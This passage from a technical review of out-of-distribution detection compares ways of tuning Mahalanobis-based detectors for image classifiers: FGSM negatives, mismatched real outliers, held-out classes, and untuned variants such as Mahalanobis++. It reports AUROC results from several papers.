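The step gains 12 points when its size is tuned on real outliers, but loses 11 when it is tuned on FGSM images. But on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the step raised the share of the same outliers caught under FGSM tuning from 57.2% to 74.1%.

The better feature model also made poor transfer less damaging. With the alteration included, it averaged 89.6% under FGSM tuning, compared with 83.8% for the Mahalanobis detector. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it caught 70.4% of LSUN images, compared with 38.4% for the Mahalanobis detector. In the formula, a more accurate score at each layer raises $D'$, which partly makes up for a low cosine. The model still did worse than with matched tuning, where it averaged 96.6%.

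The choice of outliers may also make FGSM negatives look more effective than they would on other outliers. FGSM leaves a fine-grained pattern across the image, and shrinking a photograph can too. If the same layers respond to both, weights learned from FGSM would work unusually well on the shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN images, and less well on outliers without such traces. The 2018 DenseNet results fit this idea, since using FGSM negatives barely reduced detection performance on those two sets, but the CIFAR-100 ResNet results don't. No experiment has compared shrunken and clean versions of the same outliers under both kinds of tuning.

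Despite these problems, other researchers have used FGSM negatives to avoid collecting outliers. Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, use them to train a detector that also works for medical image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a scan. They point out that FGSM works with a segmentation mask as well as with a class label. Their detector estimates the distribution of normal values separately for each channel and learns one weight per channel, whereas the Mahalanobis method learns one per block. The regression therefore has many more weights to fit to the attack, so it probably depends even more on whether FGSM images resemble the outliers the detector will encounter.

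## What happens when the tuning outliers differ from the real ones?

Someone tuning the layer weights may have some outliers, but probably not from the same source as those the detector will face in use. The results then depend heavily on which outliers they choose. Some can work nearly as well as outliers from the right source, but others can leave the detector worse than guessing. In the experiments that allow a direct comparison, real outliers from the wrong source were on average no better for tuning than FGSM images.

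### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed a test for this situation. It uses three datasets: normal images, outliers for tuning, and outliers from another source for testing. For each detector, they did the following:

1. They trained whatever networks the detector needs on normal images.
2. They fitted its remaining settings, including the threshold, to separate other normal images from the tuning outliers.
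3. They measured its accuracy on new normal images and the test outliers, giving both groups equal weight.
4. They repeated this for every compatible combination of datasets and averaged the results.

This came to 308 combinations per method. For comparison, they ran the usual evaluation on 46 pairs, using the same outlier dataset for tuning and testing.

The most extreme method was a network trained directly to tell normal images from the tuning outliers. Its accuracy was almost perfect when the test outliers came from the same dataset as those used for tuning, but averaged 68% on a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. The reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper saw this danger in matched tuning and compared such tuning to two-class classification.

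The usual evaluation generally overrated methods more when they had more freedom to fit the tuning outliers. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. Shafaei and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis detector, which has one weight per block and therefore more freedom than ODIN, but far less than a whole network.

Their accuracy figures combine the effects of a badly placed threshold and poorly chosen layer weights, because the tuning outliers determine both. Suppose normal scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the tuning outliers have mean −6 and the same variance. The best threshold is −3. If the real outliers have mean −2, the detector catches only 16% of them and its accuracy is 58%, although its AUROC is 92%. A user can avoid this failure by setting the threshold on normal images alone. Poorly chosen layer weights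 are harder to avoid, because they make the scores worse at ranking outliers below normal images.

### The Mahalanobis detector with the wrong outliers

Techapanurak and colleagues applied the three-dataset test to the Mahalanobis detector, using AUROC instead of accuracy so that the comparison didn't depend on a threshold. They trained DenseNets and Wide ResNets (ResNets with more channels per layer) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, five times each. They kept outlier sets from the original test, such as handwritten digits, clothing and pure noise, and added others, including house numbers, scenes and photographs of food.

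The table gives the AUROC for two of the outlier sets. Each mismatched figure is the average from tuning on each of the other outlier sets, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Classifier | Test outliers | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN, mismatched | Mahalanobis, matched | Mahalanobis, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.3% | 89.8% | 98.9% | 82.9% (27.9) |
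| | TinyImageNet | 92.7% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 93.0% (10.3) |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 77.4% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 68.9% (29.7) |
| | TinyImageNet | 77.1% | 86.1% | 96.8% | 75.3% (26.0) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 90.5% | 99.3% | 98.6% (0.8) |
| | TinyImageNet | 89.2% | 89.4% | 99.2% | 97.0% (5.0) |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.8% | 83.1% | 98.0% | 86.7% (16.7) |
| | TinyImageNet | 76.7% | 84.6% | 97.8% | 88.3% (16.1) |

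The published caption describes each row as the tuning dataset, but this must be a mistake. The maximum softmax probability needs no tuning, and its figures in these rows match those from the ordinary test on the same outliers.

How much the mismatch hurts depends on the classifier. On the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, the mismatched Mahalanobis detector still beat the maximum softmax probability, which needs no tuning outliers, on 11 of 12 outlier sets. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, it lost on 9 of 13.

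The averages include some runs that did worse than chance. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet with SVHN, the AUROC averages 68.9%, with a standard deviation of 29.7 points. The standard deviation could be at most 24 points if every AUROC lay between 50% and 100%, so in some runs the detector must have ranked house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-100 images more often than not.

No tuning set worked best for every kind of outlier. With the CIFAR-100 Wide ResNet, scenes and Gaussian noise were among the best tuning data for detecting TinyImageNet, while handwritten digits and printed letters were best for detecting clothing. A user would need some idea of what the real outliers will look like before choosing a tuning set.

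Tuning on the real outliers doesn't always help much. With food photographs as the outliers for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the Mahalanobis detector reached 67.1% when tuned on them and 62.7% when tuned on different outliers, while the maximum softmax probability reached 84.4%. Tuning chooses how to weight the layers, and no weighting will work well if no layer detects the outliers well.

A small flaw in the tuning images can make the detector much worse. Techapanurak and colleagues found a black frame two pixels wide, apparently added by mistake, around the cropped TinyImageNet and LSUN images distributed by Liang and colleagues. They ran the experiments with and without the frame. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the average AUROC on SVHN was 82.9% without the frame and 72.2% with it, although SVHN's house-number images were the same and only two of the eleven tuning sets had changed. If nothing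 else differed, the AUROC for those two must have fallen by almost 60 points on average. The regression may have learned to rely on layers that respond to a frame, which house numbers don't have.

### Tuning on house numbers, scenes or attacks

Kamoi and Kobayashi report results for individual combinations of tuning and test outliers, so we can see which ones fail. The next table gives the AUROC of the full Mahalanobis method on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues' FGSM results come from a different run, so the closest comparisons are within the rows from Kamoi and Kobayashi.

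| Tuned on | Run by | SVHN | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same outliers as in the test | Both groups | 98.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| SVHN | Kamoi and Kobayashi | (matched) | 58.4% | 43.4% |
| TinyImageNet | Kamoi and Kobayashi | 90.9% | (matched) | 98.4% |
| LSUN | Kamoi and Kobayashi | 92.5% | 98.0% | (matched) |
| FGSM images | Lee and colleagues | 84.4% | 87.9% | 82.3% |
| FGSM images | Kamoi and Kobayashi | 93.2% | 76.3% | 65.4% |

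Tuning on images of house numbers lowers the AUROC from 98.2% to 58.4% on TinyImageNet and to 43.4% on LSUN. But with weights tuned on either of those sets, the detector still recognizes house numbers fairly well. Tuning on TinyImageNet works almost as well for LSUN as tuning on LSUN itself, and vice versa. This may be partly because both sets consist of shrunken photographs and could share traces of the resizing.

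In both runs, FGSM images are clearly better than house numbers for tuning a detector of TinyImageNet or LSUN images. For detecting house numbers, tuning on FGSM images gives 84.4% in Lee and colleagues' run, which is below what tuning on TinyImageNet or LSUN achieves, but 93.2% in Kamoi and Kobayashi's, which is slightly above it.

Their results for the other CIFAR classifiers are firmer evidence because all the figures come from the same paper. Across the two DenseNets and two ResNets, FGSM tuning did better than SVHN tuning in all eight tests on TinyImageNet and LSUN, averaging 91.0% AUROC compared with 76.4%. On SVHN, FGSM tuning did worse than both TinyImageNet and LSUN tuning for three of the four classifiers. It averaged 86.9%, compared with 94.2% for TinyImageNet tuning and 94.6% for LSUN tuning. Most of that gap comes from the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where FGSM tuning reached 67.5% and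 tuning on either real outlier set reached about 96%.

### Why transfer works better in one direction

The simplified model in the previous section cannot explain why tuning on TinyImageNet works well for detecting SVHN but tuning on SVHN works badly for detecting TinyImageNet. In that model, transfer depends on a cosine that measures how similarly two kinds of abnormal input change the layers' scores, and the cosine is the same in both directions. Tuning on TinyImageNet gives 90.9% on SVHN, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.62. With that cosine, the model predicts about 90% on TinyImageNet after tuning on SVHN, but the actual result is 58.4%.

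At least one of the model's assumptions must therefore be wrong. In the model, scores have the same covariance for every group of images, but the scores of house numbers may vary differently from those of photographs. The model also omits the step size of the input perturbation, which, like the weights, has to transfer from the tuning outliers to the real ones.

Kamoi and Kobayashi studied this alteration in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The alteration should bring features closer to the nearest class. They found that it moved the features of house numbers more than those of normal images, the reverse of the pattern Anthony and Kamnitsas describe. It still helped, because a large enough step overshot. At a step size of 0.01, the average distance of normal images was still lower than without the alteration, while that of house numbers had become much larger. With features from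 several layers, the alteration raised the AUROC from 98.37% to 99.14%.

An example shows why such a step may not suit other outliers. Suppose a step of size $\varepsilon$ changes the squared distance by

$$\Delta = -g\varepsilon + h\varepsilon^2$$

where $g$ measures the initial pull towards the class and $h$ measures how strongly the change curves back.

| Image | $g$ | $h$ | $\Delta$ at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $\Delta$ at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
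|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal image | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | −19 | −100 |
| Outlier used for tuning | 30,000 | 6,000,000 | −24 | +300 |
| Outlier met later | 30,000 | 1,000,000 | −29 | −200 |

Tuning would select the larger step, because it pushes the tuning outlier away and draws the normal image closer. But the same step draws the later outlier closer by twice as much as the normal image, which makes it harder to detect. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the alteration did not always help and that its effect varied with the network and the dataset. They did not test how much of the loss in the cross-tests came from the step size and how much from the layer weights.

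Using the marginal score, which ignores class labels, made some of the failures less severe. After tuning on SVHN, this version of the detector reached 85.1% on TinyImageNet and 76.7% on LSUN with the CIFAR-100 ResNet, compared with 58.4% and 43.4% for the original. But it did worse than the original with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet when tuned on LSUN, where it detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 78.8%, compared with 97.9%.

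Adding ODIN's score to the regression was the more reliable change. Across the 36 tests with mismatched real outliers, including those on the SVHN classifiers, it never lowered the AUROC by more than 0.1 points and sometimes raised it a lot. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet tuned on SVHN, the AUROC on LSUN rose from 86.1% to 98.4%. In the worst case, the CIFAR-100 ResNet tuned on SVHN, the AUROC on LSUN rose only from 43.4% to 51.9%. With FGSM tuning, adding ODIN's score sometimes lowered the AUROC substantially.

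### Holding out training classes

A user without outliers can also make substitutes from the training data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) leave out some of the training classes, train a new network on the rest, and treat images of the missing classes as outliers. They repeat this with different random choices of classes and choose the detector settings with the best average AUROC. The detector then uses those settings on the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

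They compared this with tuning on Gaussian noise and on FGSM images. They describe adversarial tuning as absent from the literature on out-of-distribution detection, but Lee and colleagues had already used it in 2018. Nor did they test the Mahalanobis detector. Their five detectors were:

- ReAct, which caps large feature values.
- ASH, which removes small feature values.
- KNN, which measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image in feature space.
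- VRA and PLF, which reshape the feature values with more flexible functions.

They tested each detector on 27 combinations of classifier and outlier set, drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. The table shows how often each kind of tuning data gave the highest AUROC in their published figures.

| Detector | Settings to tune | Gaussian noise | FGSM images | Held-out classes | Ties for first |
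|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 0 |
| ASH | 1 | 7 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| KNN | 1 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| VRA | 3 | 6 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| PLF | 7 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 0 |

As tuning data, FGSM images ranked first most often only for ASH, which has one setting. Held-out classes ranked first most often for the other four detectors, and their lead was largest for PLF, which has seven settings. Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with more settings can overfit to noise or attacks. This agrees with Shafaei and colleagues' finding that freedom to fit the tuning data makes a detector look better than it is.

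Counting wins exaggerates some of the differences. For KNN on CIFAR-10, tuning on held-out classes gave better results in all six tests, but by less than 0.1 points each time. The gap was sometimes much larger for PLF. With a classifier trained on 200 ImageNet classes and textures as the test outliers, its AUROC was 88.7% after tuning on held-out classes and 78.2% after tuning on FGSM images.

Their FGSM results also depend on how they chose the attack strength. They tried three strengths and compared them by how well the tuned detector did on newly sampled images of the same kind. This may favour attacks that are easy to detect over attacks that resemble real outliers, which could have disadvantaged FGSM.

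Held-out classes come from the same source as the normal images and differ only in what they show, so tuning on them should help more with near outliers than with far ones. A comparison with the OpenOOD benchmark's tuning sets, which are real outliers, supports this. Across five detectors and four training datasets, held-out classes gave a higher average AUROC than the OpenOOD sets in 12 of 20 cases on near outliers, but in only four on far outliers. For PLF on the full ImageNet, switching from the OpenOOD set to held-out classes raised AUROC from 76.8% to 78.1% on near outliers and lowered it from 95.3% to 91.9% on far ones.

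The main drawback is having to train extra networks. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks, leaving out between one and five classes, with ten random choices for each number. They acknowledge that this could take a lot of computation for large models.

The method might suit the layer-weighting detector, which has several weights to fit and so is closer to VRA and PLF than to ASH. But weights fitted on networks trained with fewer classes would have to work on the original network, whose layers may respond differently. The Mahalanobis score also tends to be weak on near outliers, and if no layer detects the held-out classes well, they may be little help in choosing the weights.

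### What each assumption buys

The tuning methods differ in how much they assume about future outliers. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results put a price on three of the assumptions, using the same four CIFAR classifiers and three outlier sets throughout:

| What the user assumes | Tuning data | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future outliers will come from a known source | Samples from that source | 98.5% | 97.1% |
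| Future outliers will affect the layers much as some other outliers do | A different outlier dataset | 89.8% | 43.4% |
| Future outliers will affect the layers much as an attack does | FGSM images | 89.6% | 65.4% |

Knowing the source of the outliers adds about nine points on average and prevents the worst failures. Tuning on that source makes sense for a user who expects a specific kind of bad input, such as scans from a particular faulty machine, and can collect examples of it.

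Tuning on real outliers from a different source was, on average, almost no better than tuning on FGSM images. Even that comparison is biased toward the real outliers, because a third of the mismatched tests tune on TinyImageNet and test on LSUN, or the reverse, and those two datasets are similar. Without those tests, real outliers average 85.4% and FGSM images 89.0% on the same test sets. Real outliers are therefore worth using only if there is reason to expect future ones to resemble them. A mixture of many kinds might be safer, and Shafaei and colleagues recommend tuning on the widest variety available, but none of these experiments tried that with the Mahalanobis detector.

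Held-out classes require a narrower assumption, that future outliers will look like new categories from the same source as the training data. In experiments by Mondal and colleagues, they were often as good as real outliers for detecting near outliers. Nobody has measured how they would affect the layer weights.

The approach that assumes the least is to fix every setting in advance and use no abnormal images. This does little harm to a Mahalanobis score computed from the penultimate layer. *No True State-of-the-Art?* compared such a score with the maximum softmax probability on 16 pairs of datasets, and the Mahalanobis score won on 14 whether or not its remaining settings were tuned on outliers. Tuning mattered more when the classifier had only a tenth of the training data, raising the number of wins from seven to ten of the 16. With that little data, the score has to estimate its covariance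 matrix from far fewer images.

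## Can the trained detector be dropped?

The full Mahalanobis method uses negative examples to weight the layers and to choose the step size for altering each input. Using one layer and leaving the input unaltered removes the need for negative examples, as does setting the weights and step size with normal images only. Neither option works reliably with the original score. But when the features are first scaled to the same length, a single layer with no tuning beats most other detectors on ImageNet.

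### How good is the plain score?

The penultimate-layer score has nothing to tune, but its performance varies greatly between networks. It detected house numbers with an AUROC of 93.9% on Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet, but only 60.7% on the 18-layer ResNet that Ray (2026) trained on the same data in *Don't Collapse Your Features*. Ray's network was less accurate (87% compared with 94%), which may explain part of the gap. On Ray's network, the maximum softmax probability did better than the penultimate-layer score, with 85.9% on house numbers and 82.7%, compared with 57.5%, on CIFAR-100 classes that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10.

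The score's performance varies just as much among large networks. Müller and Hein computed the score for 44 ImageNet networks and averaged the share of outliers missed at the 95% threshold over five outlier sets. This average ranged from 19.7% for a large transformer to 95.5% for a ResNet trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. Random scores would miss 95%. A user without outliers to test on can't tell from the classifier's accuracy how well the score will work on their network.

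### Equal weights and a step size from normal images

*Generalized ODIN* keeps the layers and the input alteration but fits neither to outliers. It gives every layer a weight of 1 and chooses the step size that raises the scores of normal validation images the most:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_\varepsilon \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{normal}} S(\hat x_\varepsilon)$$

The search covers six values from 0.0025 to 0.08 and needs no class labels. A large rise should widen the gap between normal images and outliers if outliers' scores rise less, as they usually do, but the formula does not check this. In the previous section's example of a step that overshoots, the rule would pick 0.01, which separates one outlier from normal images but makes the other harder to detect.

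The results can be compared with those from training on FGSM images, because Lee and colleagues tested the same DenseNet architecture. The table gives the percentage of outliers caught at the 95% threshold.

| Training data | Outliers | Tuned on the same outliers | Tuned on FGSM images | No abnormal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| | TinyImageNet | 95.0 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
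| | LSUN | 97.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5 | 62.2 | 43.3 |
| | TinyImageNet | 86.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
| | LSUN | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Mean | | 90.6 | 87.1 | 80.2 |

FGSM training did better than no tuning in five of the six cases, by seven points on average. This is some of the best evidence that the regression learns something useful from adversarial examples, but it is not conclusive. The last column comes from separately trained networks, and the table leaves out the CIFAR-100 ResNet, on which FGSM training did worst. Equal weights on the raw scores are also a weak baseline, because they give more influence to layers with more features.

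The same experiments support the suspicion that resizing artifacts make some outliers easy to detect. With the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the untuned detector caught 82.6% of the shrunken LSUN images but only 31.6% of the cropped ones. A detector using the maximum softmax probability caught 23.7% of the shrunken images and 23.0% of the cropped ones, so the cropped images are not much harder for every detector.

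The untuned detector did much worse on DomainNet, a collection of larger images that shows the same 345 classes in photographs, sketches and other kinds of picture. *Generalized ODIN* trained a ResNet on photographs of half the classes and used photographs of the other half as outliers. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.6%, compared with 75.1% for the maximum softmax probability. It caught 2.4% of quick line drawings of the unfamiliar classes, fewer than random scores would, but detected random noise almost perfectly. The equal weights, the step size or the distance itself could be responsible for the poor results, because the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

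### Subtracting what all classes share

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, keep to one layer and change the score. They fit a second Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels. If its mean is $\mu_0$ and its covariance is $\Sigma_0$, the squared distance to it is

$$d_0^2(x) = \big(f(x)-\mu_0\big)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_0\big)$$

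The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts this from the distance to each class before taking the smallest:

$$R(x) = -\min_c\big(d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x)\big) = M(x) + d_0^2(x)$$

Apart from a constant factor and offset, this score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It compares how well the nearest class fits the features with how well the training data as a whole fits them. An input gets a high score only if a specific class fits its features better than the training data as a whole does.

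The subtraction removes every direction in which the classes have the same mean. The overall covariance is the sum of two parts, $\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B$, where $\Sigma$ is the tied covariance and $B$ measures the spread of the class means. It is always possible to choose coordinates $z_i$ in which $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and $B$ is diagonal, with entries $b_i$. If $m_{c,i}$ and $m_{0,i}$ are the class mean and overall mean in those coordinates, then

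$$d_c^2 - d_0^2 = \sum_i\left[(z_i-m_{c,i})^2 - \frac{(z_i-m_{0,i})^2}{1+b_i}\right]$$

Where $b_i = 0$, every class mean equals the overall mean, and the two terms cancel for any input. The ten class means of a CIFAR-10 network differ along at most nine directions, so with 512 features the two terms cancel in at least 503 directions.

This helps with near outliers because the other directions mostly add noise to the plain score. Ren and colleagues show this with simulated data that has 1,024 features. In the first feature, two classes have means of −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the outliers have means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 features have the same distribution for all inputs. An outlier lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class in the first feature, but random variation in the other features nearly hides this, as in a similar simulation by Maciejewski and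 colleagues. The plain score has an AUROC of only 83%. The relative score cancels the 1,023 uninformative terms, so it averages about 0 for normal inputs and 56 for outliers, and separates them perfectly.

They found the same pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The outliers were clearly further away only in the 120 directions of largest variance. The remaining directions contributed much of the total distance but did not separate the two groups.

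The next table gives the AUROC for several near-outlier tasks. Two use text-like data: bacterial DNA sequences, with outliers from unfamiliar bacterial classes, and written user requests, with outliers that fall outside what the system covers.

| Network | Training data and outliers | Maximum softmax probability | Plain score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
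| | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| | Bacterial DNA | 66.5% | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| Pre-trained transformer, then fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| | Bacterial DNA | 72.0% | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| | User requests | 97.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% |

The relative score helped all three networks trained from scratch, but it helped the fine-tuned transformers only on DNA. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the features that the classes share, which leaves less for the subtraction to cancel. Results from pre-trained networks without fine-tuning support this, since the relative score beat the plain score by 3 to 16.5 points on every task. On DNA, the plain score of such a network was worse than guessing, at 48.5%.

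The DNA experiments also show that the plain score can get worse as the classifier improves. Between an early and a later point in training the network built from scratch, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. Someone who chose when to stop training by accuracy alone would have ended up with a plain score barely better than chance. The relative score's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off.

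But according to Kamoi and Kobayashi's low-variance account, the cancelled directions include much of what makes far outliers easy to detect. Their marginal score, $-d_0^2$, detected house numbers as well as the original score did, and the relative score subtracts that information. The information helps little with near outliers. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers for CIFAR-100, the marginal score reached only 52.9%. Ren and colleagues did not test far outliers, but Müller and Hein did. With one convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the relative score missed fewer images than the plain score on one of two near-outlier sets, and more on all three far sets. The differences were at most three points.

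### Scaling features to unit length

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance, and does the same to each new input:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2}$$

The rest of the plain score stays the same, and there is still nothing to tune. Müller and Hein introduced the change after finding that feature lengths vary far more than they would under the Gaussian model. The squared length of a Gaussian vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ averages $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$. With a thousand features, random variation around this average largely cancels out, so vectors of one class should have nearly the same length. In the Swin transformer they examined, lengths varied widely both within and between classes.

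If feature vectors are not scaled to the same length, the Mahalanobis distance can miss an outlier that has an unusual direction but a short vector. Suppose that in one direction, the features of a class normally deviate by 5% of the vector's length. If a typical length is 10, the fitted standard deviation is about 0.5. An outlier of length 10 that deviates by 20% of its length is four standard deviations away, which adds 16 to the squared distance. If its length is only 3, it deviates by 0.6, or 1.2 standard deviations, and adds 1.4. Its short length also adds little to the distance, because normal lengths vary so much. After scaling to length 1, both outliers deviate by 0.2, compared with a normal 0.05, and both add 16.

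In the Swin network, inputs with short feature vectors got scores that looked normal, whether or not they were outliers. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the outliers' feature vectors and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains why the plain score sometimes accepts images of a single colour, which activate the network weakly and produce short feature vectors. In a test of three networks on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, the plain score missed at least 10% of the images for 5 kinds with one network, 10 with another and 14 with the third. Mahalanobis++ missed less than 10% of every kind with all three networks.

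Scaling also makes the tied covariance more accurate. In the Swin network, the typical difference between a class's variance and the shared variance fell from about half to about a third. False alarms also spread more evenly over the classes. At the 95% threshold, the plain score rejected normal images from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, while Mahalanobis++ rejected normal images from 728.

The following averages cover all 44 ImageNet networks and the five outlier sets of the OpenOOD benchmark.

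| Score | Outliers missed, original features | Outliers missed, unit-length features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | (not applicable) |
| Plain Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |

The relative score is barely better than the plain one here, perhaps because the 1,000 class means can span nearly every direction in many of these networks, so few terms cancel completely. Scaling helps much more, reducing the share of missed outliers for 41 of the 44 networks. The three exceptions are an ordinary ResNet and two transformers. The transformers' feature lengths already varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts, which fits the explanation.

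On NINCO, a set of near outliers that its makers checked for ImageNet objects, scaling reduced the Swin network's share of missed outliers from 58.2% to 31.3%. The plain score also missed 31.3% with the transformer that fitted the Gaussian assumptions well. Müller and Hein note that most of the other outlier sets contain some images of ImageNet classes, which limits how well any detector can do on them. The average improvement across all 44 networks was 10.9 points on NINCO and 7.6 points on the five sets together.

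### Comparing an input with every class

*MahaVar* adds a second term to Mahalanobis++, the variance of the squared distances from an input to all the classes:

$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c^2(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\big[d_c^2(x)\big]$$

A normal input should be close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances to the classes have a high variance. Suppose the squared distance between any two of ten class means is 100. An input exactly at one class mean has one squared distance of 0 and nine of 100, so the variance is 900. An outlier equally far from all ten has a variance of zero. The variance is a poor detector by itself, with an average AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet, but it adds information to the smallest distance.

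However, the method uses outliers to set the weight $\alpha$. *MahaVar* chose it separately for each ImageNet network, using validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test sets, so this is partly matched tuning. For one ResNet, raising $\alpha$ from the best value of 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the AUROC on validation images from 92.8% to 89.3%. A variant that replaces the sum with a ratio needs no $\alpha$ and did about as well on the only network with results, scoring 88.4% compared with 88.2%.

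The OpenOOD results put the gains in proportion. The table gives the average AUROC, with the ImageNet column covering three networks.

| Score | Uses outliers for tuning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 89.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| Plain Mahalanobis | No | 88.1% | 66.9% | 80.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 90.8% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| MahaVar | Yes | 91.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% |

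The plain score has a lower AUROC than the maximum softmax probability on all three benchmarks. Scaling the features raises its AUROC above that baseline, with gains of 16 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.5 on ImageNet. The tuned variance term adds at most about one more point, so a user who refuses to tune on outliers loses little accuracy in detection. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ also beat all 14 other detectors apart from MahaVar, even though several of them had settings tuned on validation outliers.

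This table omits the layer-weighting detector, but Krumpl and colleagues found that it did far worse than the plain score on OpenOOD's outlier sets for ImageNet. Their version fits the layer weights to held-out outliers, so a lack of real negative examples can't explain the poor result.

### Combining layers without outliers

A single layer may still miss outliers that stand out only in earlier layers. Several methods therefore use many layers but weight them using normal data alone.

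One of them compares Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of channels responds at the same positions in an image. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) proposed it. For each class and layer, the method stores the smallest and largest value of every matrix entry over the training images. A new image gets a deviation at each layer, which measures how far its entries fall outside the stored range for its predicted class. As *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) describes, the method scales the deviation $\delta_\ell$ at each layer by its average over normal validation images:

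$$\Delta(x) = \sum_\ell \frac{\delta_\ell(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{val}}[\delta_\ell]}$$

The weight of a layer is thus one divided by its average deviation on normal images. If that average is 10 at one layer and 0.5 at another, an image with deviations of 12 and 1.5 gets 12/10 + 1.5/0.5 = 4.2. The second layer contributes more because its deviation is three times the average. The threshold can also come from normal data. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) places it at the 95th percentile of the total deviation for normal inputs.

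This puts the layers on a common scale but doesn't give more weight to the ones that respond best to a particular outlier. The stored ranges are also coarse. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* reports that they can work very well for far outliers but not for fine distinctions, such as telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

Newer methods join the features of several layers into one vector and compute a single Mahalanobis distance, so there are no layer scores to weight. Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, point out that this can detect combinations of features that separate scores miss. If the two correlated features in the earlier example came from different layers, adding the layers' squared distances would give both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ a total of 2. The joint distance would still differ between the two points because it accounts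 for the correlation.

The inverse covariance matrix replaces the weights and depends only on normal data. Every direction still counts equally on average, so a layer with 512 features has roughly four times the influence of one with 128. The long vector also needs a larger covariance matrix, which Hossain and colleagues stabilise with shrinkage. This moves the estimate towards a multiple of the identity matrix by an amount calculated from the training data.

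They also select layers without outliers. For a layer with $D$ features, they divide the variance along each principal direction by the total to get shares $p_i$, and compute the entropy per feature:

$$\rho = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Hossain and colleagues keep the penultimate layer and add the layers at which $\rho$ drops most, on the theory that a sharp drop marks where the network discards irrelevant detail. But $\rho$ also depends on the layer's width. If the variance is spread evenly over $D$ features, the entropy is $\ln D$ and $\rho$ is $(\ln D)/D$, which is 0.022 for 256 features and 0.012 for 512. In a network that gets wider with depth, the rule may therefore just pick the layers where the width increases. The near-outlier results that Hossain and colleagues emphasise also include new, corrupted or redrawn pictures of ImageNet classes, which don't count as outliers under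 OpenOOD's definition.

Krumpl and colleagues take features from shallow to deep layers, scale each layer's vector to unit length and join them all. They then split the result into its main directions of variation and a remainder. The score multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within the main directions by the squared length of the remainder:

$$S(x) = -\,d^2_{\text{main}}(x)\cdot \lVert r(x)\rVert^2$$

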